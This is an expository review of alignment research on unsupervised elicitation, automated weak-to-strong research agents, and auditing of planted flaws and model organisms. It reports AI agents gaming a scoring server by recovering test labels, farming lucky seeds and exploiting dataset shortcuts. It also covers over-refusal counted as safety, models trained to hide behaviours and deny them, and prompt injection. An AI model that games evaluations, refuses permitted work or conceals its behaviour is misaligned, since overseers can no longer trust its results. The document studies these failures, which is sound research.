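The consistency term may have contributed little to the original success. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, does not use consistency. Burns, Ye and colleagues tested a version of PCA that scored 70.1%, about a point below CCS, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods made similar predictions.

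Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the features resembling truth this closely are few enough for people to list them and pick the right one. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more rules of logic to the loss might rule out the banana feature, but it probably wouldn't rule out the beliefs of someone who is consistent but wrong.

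### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by asking for more than consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a model label a whole dataset and searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = *α* × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm shows the model every labelled example except one, records the log probability the model gives to the missing label, and sums the results over all the examples. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, both labelled "true".

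Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. To avoid contradiction, one statement in each pair must be labeled true and the other false. The labels "false, true, false, true" fit the model's concept of harmlessness, so each is easy to predict from the others. The labels "true, false, false, true" also avoid contradiction but follow no obvious concept. If the model gave each label a probability of 0.9 in the first set and 0.5 in the second, mutual predictability would be −0.42 for the first set and −2.77 for the second.

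The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, has the model label it based on the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck with bad early labels. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels or use them as examples in a prompt.

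The results were very good. The first column of figures in the table shows the accuracy of models trained on the benchmark's correct labels or, for Alpaca, on labels from crowdworkers.

| Task | Given labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the better of two responses (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
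| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | No result given |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so ICM elicited an ability that human labels would not have taught. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. The researchers thought their first results seemed too good to be true, so they deleted the labels from their files and reran the experiment. A co-author also replicated it with separate code.

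They also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, and gave the model pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned it. The model had no way to know about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can only recover a concept that the model already associates with the task.

### Simple methods that come close

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM on the same datasets. On the maths and Alpaca tasks, they had the model label the data directly, removed contradictions and fine-tuned it on the result. This nearly matched training on correct labels. On Alpaca, the model's accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled ones. These datasets are evidently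 an easy test for elicitation methods.

They also suspect that some correct labels leaked into the TruthfulQA result. By their account, the consistency rule for that dataset used the ground truth to determine which responses must share a label. For one question about European cities, it required several contradictory responses to be all true or all false. A model that recognised one of them as false could label the rest correctly without knowing anything about them.

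When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were correct. Stopping at the peak would have required labels, which the method is supposed to work without.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for ICM's success. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that are simple by the pretrained model's standards, which helps prevent overfitting when there are few correct labels. But labels based on political leaning, or on what a confident expert believes, might be just as simple.

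### A feature more prominent than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) argues that earlier datasets made these methods look better than they were. The datasets often had no feature more prominent than truth, contained equal numbers of right and wrong examples, and included only questions the model could answer. The researchers built new tests without these conveniences.

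They tried CCS, PCA, several combinations of probes, and bootstrapping, in which a model labels some examples and then labels again with its own labels in the prompt. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and Shrivastava and colleagues had found its labels similarly accurate.

They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which uses correct labels on an easy task and relies on the training carrying over to a harder one. They trained their probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge maths solutions and computer commands.

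For the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added a sentence attributing one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, and within 2 points when they changed the tense.

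This experiment is unusually clean because the problems and solutions stayed the same when the professor's opinion was added. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did more damage because it was more prominent to the model. That is plausible, but they did not measure prominence separately. Also, a model that is unsure of the arithmetic has good reason to give a professor's opinion some weight, so part of the fall may reflect a sensible judgement based on bad evidence.

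The other tests in this group used features that were already in the data. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except an ensemble of PCA probes produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched sexual explicitness. The model had only 8 billion parameters and may not have known whether many of the political statements were true, but someone using these methods would still have received labels for political leaning instead of accuracy.

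*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes addressing prominent distractions by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with the professor and found no appreciable improvement.

### Unbalanced training data

Someone looking for malicious code will probably have thousands of harmless programs and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested whether this imbalance matters by varying the share of correct maths solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%.

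CCS and PCA did significantly worse, as expected, when the training set contained only correct solutions, but with only wrong solutions they did as well as with a balanced set, or better. Both methods should fail in either case. If every solution is wrong, for example, then every statement ending in "True" is false and every statement ending in "False" is true, so subtracting the average for each ending should remove the information about truth along with the information about the last word. Perhaps wrong solutions vary more in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation for the probes to detect.

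The second test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. With the 8-billion version, it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

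The easy-to-hard probe never used the unbalanced training data, so the imbalance couldn't hurt it. Its success with the larger model is encouraging for anyone who has correct labels on an easier task.

Some methods did poorly even with balanced data, so imbalance doesn't explain all the low scores. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues blame distractions such as answer length, although the paper's appendix describes the safe and malicious sequences as similar in length. The data may also contain a dataset shortcut, a pattern that lets a method predict the label without the ability the task is meant to test. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could gain some accuracy by recognising that model's style.

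### Questions without a right answer

For the last test, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and the opinions in between.

They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths:

relative confidence = ½Var(maths) ÷ [½Var(maths) + ½Var(politics) + ¼(difference in means)²]

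If the maths and political scores have the same average but variances of 4 and 0.25 respectively, relative confidence is about 94%. If the two sets of scores look identical, it is 50%. All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths.

The low figures have more than one cause. Bootstrapping ended up labelling every politically liberal answer as correct, which is the overconfidence the test was meant to detect. Other probes had learned to tell maths from politics, which pushes the two averages apart and lowers relative confidence even if the probe does not rate one opinion as more likely to be correct than another. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic and that the obvious difference between its halves caused this second failure. A mixture of easy and unsolved maths problems would be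 a fairer test.

### How much of the success came from the datasets?

There is little sign that researchers tuned ICM on its test answers. Wen and colleagues adjusted *α* based on how fast the search ran, without using a validation set, and each main test had more than 900 questions. Lucky settings can't explain leads of 10 points or more over CCS, though the possible leak in TruthfulQA might have inflated one of them.

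CCS depended more on labels. Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", which makes the probes look better than they might in real use. They also took activations from the layer where CCS did best on the unmodified maths problems. This favours CCS on those problems, so it may exaggerate how much its performance fell when the professor appeared.

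The best-supported quirk is that the datasets have no feature more prominent than truth. Farquhar and colleagues explained how this would help, and both teams saw accuracy fall when they added such a feature. The evidence on balanced data is mixed, since CCS still worked with a training set of wrong solutions. The test with political opinions shows a weakness, but it measures confidence and doesn't explain the high accuracy on earlier datasets.

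A professor's opinion can mislead both a probe and a model that answers directly. CCS might therefore keep some of its lead over direct questioning while becoming much less useful for identifying what is true.

These experiments have not yet tested ICM itself or weak-to-strong methods such as the confidence loss (which resembles the second term of CCS) against the professor. They are worth testing because people continue to build on this work, including in a weak-to-strong method that AI agents developed using CCS. If one of these methods learned the wrong feature in real use, its labels could still look confident and consistent, and nobody would have the correct answers to reveal the mistake.

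## Automated researchers optimising a weak-to-strong score

The agents that built on CCS were part of an Anthropic experiment in which AI systems did weak-to-strong research largely on their own. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and the ceiling that the student closes.

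The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The student had to decide which of two chat responses was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

Each agent had its own workspace, and the agents shared findings and code. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's article about the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

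The comparison with the two researchers was uneven, since the agents started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. The scoring system matters more for overfitting. The team kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces, but the design let an agent send its predictions for the test questions to a server as often as it liked, and the server checked them against the labels and returned a PGR.

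### Correcting the teacher's labels

One of the agents' methods, which Wen and colleagues call EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. (EM is expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating missing labels and estimating how the observed ones arose.) It works like this:

1. Before any training, the student says which response is better. It does so for several wordings of the prompt and with the two responses in both orders, and the method records how strongly it leans each time.
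2. For each question, the method notes how confident the teacher is, how the student leans on average, how much the student's answers vary, and whether the student and teacher agree.
3. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on questions with those features. It has no correct labels, so it looks for the error rates that make the teacher's labels most probable.
4. It combines the student's leaning with the teacher's label to get a corrected label, in the form of a probability.
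5. The student trains on the corrected labels. The method then uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again and correct the labels again. It goes through this cycle twice.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher prefers response B. Let *s* be the probability that the student gives to A, and *r* the chance that the teacher is right on questions of this kind. Then:

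probability that A is better = *s*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*r*]

| Student's probability for A | Teacher's reliability | Corrected probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% |

In the first row, the student's answer outweighs the label from an unreliable teacher. In the second, the teacher is reliable enough for its label to prevail. In the third, the student favours neither answer, so the label still favours B and the method corrects nothing. EM Posterior can improve on the teacher only where the student's first answers carry some information.

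Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, used CCS to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. It then adjusted the student to give confident answers that reverse when the two responses swap places. A student that always chose the longer response would pass this consistency test perfectly, and Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness in CCS. The teacher's labels push the student towards better responses, but they would not stop it from choosing by length if the teacher also favoured long responses.

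### From chat to maths, coding and production

The students trained on two preference datasets, and the chat test drew on those and on two others, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. A high PGR therefore shows that the trained students could handle new kinds of chat question. But the agents had picked their methods using scores on those same questions, so the score doesn't show how the methods would do on chat data that wasn't used to choose them.

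Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed themselves to tune the settings but not to add or remove components. The production trial used EM Posterior.

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | Chat (used in development) | PGR 0.97 |
| Best method | Mathematics | PGR 0.94 |
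| Best method | Coding | PGR 0.47 |
| Second method | Mathematics | PGR 0.75 |
| Second method | Coding | Harmful |
| EM Posterior | Chat (used in development) | PGR 0.78 |
| EM Posterior | Production training of Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.5 points, within noise |

The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics, which is good evidence that its success on chat was not just luck with the test questions. It scored much lower on coding, though still double the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much weaker on coding than on mathematics. That would explain why it did harm on coding.

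In the production trial, the team used EM Posterior to train Claude Sonnet 4 on preferences about how helpful chat responses were. The research post names this method, which scored well below the best on chat. However, Anthropic describes the trial as a test of the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method failed in production. Nobody has reported a production trial of the method that reached 0.97.

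Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit Sonnet 4's knowledge. They asked the model to choose A or B in a single token. Its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels, as in the last row of the Bayes example. Letting it reason before answering might have produced stronger preferences, but they did not try this.

That explanation is plausible, and it implies that the method works only if a quick choice between A and B is informative enough to correct the teacher. This was true with the small Qwen student and public chat data, but the agents had no reason to check whether it would be true elsewhere. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structures particular to the data and models they were developed on.

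### Shortcuts that pass out-of-distribution tests

The team chose chat for the main experiment because the agents had found ways to score well on the other two tasks without learning anything from the teacher or the student. In the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could mark the solutions with that answer as correct and ignore the teacher.

The coding data had a less obvious shortcut. The researchers had balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't predict the label from difficulty alone. They had also collected solutions from several language models to avoid tying the labels to one model's style. But some of those models wrote correct code more often than others, which introduced a new bias. The agents learned to group the solutions by the model that had probably written them and use each group's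 success rate to predict the labels.

Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs. This is a good way to check code, but it doesn't help a supervisor whose task has no such test, which is the situation the experiment is supposed to represent.

Researchers usually catch dataset shortcuts with out-of-distribution tests, and the team had one for each task. The mathematics test used problems from the American AIME competition instead of the training collection, and the coding test used harder problems than those in training. Methods that relied on the shortcuts passed these tests too.

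They could do so because the new problems differed in source or difficulty but kept the pattern the agents were using. Suppose five of eight solutions to a problem give the answer 12, and the other three give different answers. Counting answers would favour the five, whether the problem is about fractions or number theory, and this choice is reliable if the models usually get such problems right. A harder test might lower the score a little, but it would also lower the score of a method that did not use this shortcut. To expose the shortcut, researchers would need problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong about as often as it was right.

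Simplicity doesn't protect a method against this either. Wen and colleagues worried that the agents might accumulate tricks that worked on only one dataset, so they tracked the length and complexity of the code. Complexity rose at first and then levelled off while PGR kept rising. This is mildly reassuring about the chat methods, but a rule that picks the most common answer takes only a few lines of code and depends entirely on the dataset.

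### When the test set becomes a validation set

Researchers normally use a validation set to choose between versions of a method and save a test set for the final measurement. Wen and colleagues admit that, because the agents could score their methods an unlimited number of times, "our test set is a validation set with an OOD split". The agents used their test results to choose methods, so the set's unfamiliar, out-of-distribution (OOD) questions could no longer provide an independent check.

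Some of that choosing was between random seeds rather than methods. A seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and two seeds can give students of different accuracy. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, then repeated the process. If PGR varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of twenty would be expected to score about 0.09 above the average. Some of that lead could be real, because some seeds do produce better students, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much is luck.

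The agents also worked out some of the correct test labels from the scores they received. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. A limit makes it harder to try many seeds or recover labels, but it does little to stop an agent from exploiting a shortcut in the data, since the agent can work out the rule by itself and may need only one or two scores to confirm it.

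### The August study of ten alignment failures

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported much better transfer. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. It shows what happens when a similar automated search has more safeguards against overfitting, but it is not evidence about weak-to-strong training because there was no weak teacher.

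| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents submitted | Predictions for the test questions | A trained model |
| What they optimised | PGR on one chat test | A combined score on three to five benchmarks |
| Check before scoring | None described | An AI monitor read the code |
| Later tests | Mathematics, coding, production | Hidden benchmark, audits, larger models |

In August, the agents never saw the benchmark questions and a separate program ran the tests, so they couldn't label the questions with their own rules or run test programs against them. Anything an agent discovered could help only by changing the behaviour of the model it submitted. The monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

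The combined score was designed so that a method couldn't easily score well by succeeding on only one benchmark. Each benchmark result was the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, and the combined score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would average 63%, but its geometric mean would be only 43%. If it made no progress on the third, its combined score would be zero.

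The share of the gap closed by the best method ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Improvements persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also audited the models with Petri, in which one AI invents a scenario and talks to the model, and a judge scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure, in audits of one, three and five turns.

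Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and try on larger models. They point out that this made the benchmark a validation set for that choice, while Petri remained a real test. The result for all ten failures avoids this problem because it uses whichever method topped the agents' own leaderboard.

### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues had some agents work on one benchmark at a time to test whether the variety of benchmarks explained the good transfer. In a run on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised on. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the training made the model worse.

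But the same method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark for prompt injection. Someone who had tested it only there would have concluded that it transferred almost perfectly. As with the mathematics shortcut, a narrow method did well on an unfamiliar test. Chen and colleagues chose their hidden benchmarks to measure the same mechanism in a different setting, but a single benchmark of this kind can still miss a method's failures elsewhere.

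The result was clearer in their larger experiment on jailbreaks, where three teams of agents each optimised a different benchmark and succeeded on it. On three benchmarks each team had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Many methods also looked safe because they refused more requests, including harmless ones. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those they accepted.

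Even with several benchmarks, the later gains on the leaderboard may have made the models little safer. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from different points on the leaderboard. For deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method in the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Overfitting to the benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how safely such small models can behave. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the gains may have continued, but too slowly to detect with four methods.

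With these methods, scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall was small enough to pass the researchers' check, which could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The scores weren't independent, since every model answered the same questions and some started from the same base model, but the consistency suggests a real loss. In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods "largely" preserve capability.

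The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), counting only the cheating that the monitor caught. None of the 39 became a reported method. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, much as the April agents had done with random seeds. A commenter on the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes the same problem in a personal project and calls it "lottery-farming".

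### What still needs human judgement

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research can produce convincing but mistaken evidence of safety even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research. Training research agents on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones they miss. The paper cites the April experiment as an example of early automation, in which agents optimise a measure and people judge whether the results mean anything outside the experiment.

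Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is safer to automate because they use benchmarks to determine whether a method works. This removes the need to judge each method by eye, but people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what to hide, and those choices can strongly affect the score. In the jailbreak runs, if there had been only one benchmark and no check for excessive refusal, an agent could have earned a high score with a model that refused nearly everything.

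### Did the automated methods overfit?

In April, the agents selected their methods on the chat test with no limit on how often they could check their scores, so some adaptive overfitting is almost certain. It probably explains only a small part of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, since the best method did nearly as well on mathematics. It is hard to say how small, because the researchers tuned the method's settings again for mathematics. Scoring the method once on a fresh set of chat questions would give a direct estimate.

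The quirks are easier to identify for some methods than for others. The disqualified entries on mathematics and coding relied on patterns in the data and would fail on data without them. EM Posterior and the second method both relied on informative first answers from the student. Nobody has identified a comparable quirk behind the best method, but its PGR fell by half on coding, so something about that task must have suited it less.

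EM Posterior's gain disappeared in production, where the informative answers were missing. But the model, data and training system also changed, so the trial doesn't isolate the cause. Researchers could return to the Qwen student and the chat data, blur the student's first answers by increasing amounts, and measure how quickly PGR falls. They could also repeat the production trial and let Sonnet 4 reason before it chooses. If its preferences became stronger and the gain returned, the method would be more general than it appeared in the first trial.

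The August agents also tuned their methods on benchmarks, but the gains carried over to tests not used in the search. The single-benchmark runs suggest that scoring on a variety of benchmarks was one reason, since the agents, the monitor and the rules were otherwise much the same. Nobody has yet tried this design on weak-to-strong training, with agents that optimise chat, mathematics and coding together and submit a trained student instead of predictions. The mathematics and coding data would need to be fixed first, because a student can learn to recognise a model's coding style as easily as an agent can.

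## Critics and auditors tested on planted flaws

Unlike the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data, which were accidental, the flaws used to test detection methods are often planted by researchers. They add a bug to a program, or train a model to have a hidden behavior, and check whether the method finds it.

Planting a flaw gives researchers a correct answer to score against. When a reviewer finds nothing wrong with an ordinary program, it is hard to tell whether the program is sound or the reviewer missed something. When the researchers added a bug themselves, they know the reviewer missed it.

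Planting flaws can leave traces that natural flaws lack. People who insert bugs may favour certain kinds, and training a model to have one odd habit may change it in ways that ordinary training does not. A method can then score well by detecting those traces, much as some CCS probes sorted film reviews by whether they contained the word "Banana".

### CriticGPT

OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*:

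1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to add subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had found it in a code review.
2. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team did not strictly enforce this.
3. Models wrote critiques of the altered program, and the contractor rated them, knowing where the bug was.
4. A reward model learned to predict the ratings, and the critic trained to score well with it.
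5. For each new program, a search generated 28 critiques and picked one, using the reward model's score plus a bonus for each passage the critique commented on.

Inserting bugs made the ratings more reliable, because contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. In tests with GPT-4 as the rater, critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs.

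The team tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs held out from training and on natural bugs that contractors had noticed while rating ChatGPT's answers. On inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time.

Some of this drop probably reflects better human critiques. People had already spotted every natural bug in the test, so these were bugs people tend to catch. Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT avoids this problem, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs 63% of the time.

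There is also direct evidence that CriticGPT fitted the inserted bugs. Without the search step, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. But the production version of ChatGPT had more training than CriticGPT. CriticGPT found more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT with about the same amount of training, so training on inserted bugs evidently helped with natural ones too.

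McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small classifiers did poorly, so the alterations were not obvious. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so the critics can't have relied entirely on the cues the classifier used.

### Invented problems

CriticGPT reported trivial or non-existent problems less often than ChatGPT but much more often than human reviewers. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". People working with CriticGPT invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone, and wrote more thorough critiques than people working without it.

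A test that counts only the planted bugs a critic catches can reward it for writing more comments. Suppose each comment has an independent 20% chance of identifying the bug. A critique with four comments will catch it 59% of the time, and one with eight will catch it 83% of the time, but someone has to check twice as many comments. For most of the project, the team's main measure was the share of planted bugs caught, although the team also measured invented problems.

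### Critics on natural errors

The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most of this data was not code, and it had no planted flaws. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely.

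This is good evidence that the critic could find natural errors, but the difference between 24% and 6% may exaggerate its contribution. The 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of all answers, it would have led reviewers to serious problems in 6% of the total, no more than a second rater found without the critic. Some reviewers may also have accepted problems that the critic invented.

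An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to programming contest problems. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, with a critique of each. The wrong solutions contained a model's own mistakes, and a suite of tests determined which solution was wrong, so the set did not favour mistakes that people had already noticed. The task was hard, though, because the team had to sample many solutions to get correct ones but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

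OpenAI has since used a more capable reviewer on real software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it can read a whole code repository and run programs. Authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, although authors may sometimes have made unnecessary changes. The figure doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

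To estimate that, the team used problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. But this set leaves out any problems the earlier reviewer missed, so a new reviewer gets no credit for finding them. Researchers plant bugs because a complete list of natural bugs is rarely available.

### Traces of narrow training

Auditors look for hidden behaviour in a model rather than errors in a single answer. Researchers often test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to behave in a particular way. The training is usually narrow, meaning most or all examples concern that behaviour.

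Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow training makes many behaviours easy to discover. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each model before and after its narrow training, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averaged differences into words, and also added them to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions.

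One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The difference translated into words such as "culinary", and adding it made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a cake recipe. The web text used to compute the difference was unrelated to cakes.

The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send the models a limited number of prompts.

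| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Broad subject identified |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% |
| Activation differences | None | 82% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% |

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Training on a single domain, which is closer to how developers adapt models for real use, left weaker traces that were still partly detectable. The method would therefore probably score far below 91% on behaviour that arose during broad training.

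Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can predict the examples better by always representing cakes. Removing the trace made three models worse at predicting their narrow training data and two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. Here, the auditing method benefited from overfitting in the test models.

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, and one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones was enough to weaken them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above the grade for naming the broad subject. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so weaker behaviour may explain part of the change.

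Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by training small models to show the same harmless habit about equally often. One habit was mentioning submarines whenever military matters came up. They tried to identify the habits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data made the habit harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. Mixing alone therefore doesn't reliably make a test more realistic.

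Planting flaws can also make a tool look worse than it is. For *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 small models from an earlier study, keeping the same hidden decision rules but using a training method that did less damage to the models' general abilities. They report that the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, tended to become more useful for working out the rule in the models whose abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can miss things in a damaged test model that it would find in a healthy one.

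### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied how they planted behaviours in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained each model not to confess the behaviour when asked, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

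An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. Averaged across tools, its success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stronger training against confessing.

The next table shows results across all 56 models. In the automated versions of the tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

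| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a piece of text, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, automated | 53.2% |
| Continuing a response the agent has begun, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Automated text continuation reached 86.6% on the easiest group. The models in that group had learned their behaviour from documents, so asking them to write documents may reproduce parts of the training text. A behaviour learned another way might leave no such text to find. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

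Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately, by giving their output to a model and asking it for ten guesses. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The agent never used the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. One tool found signs of competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

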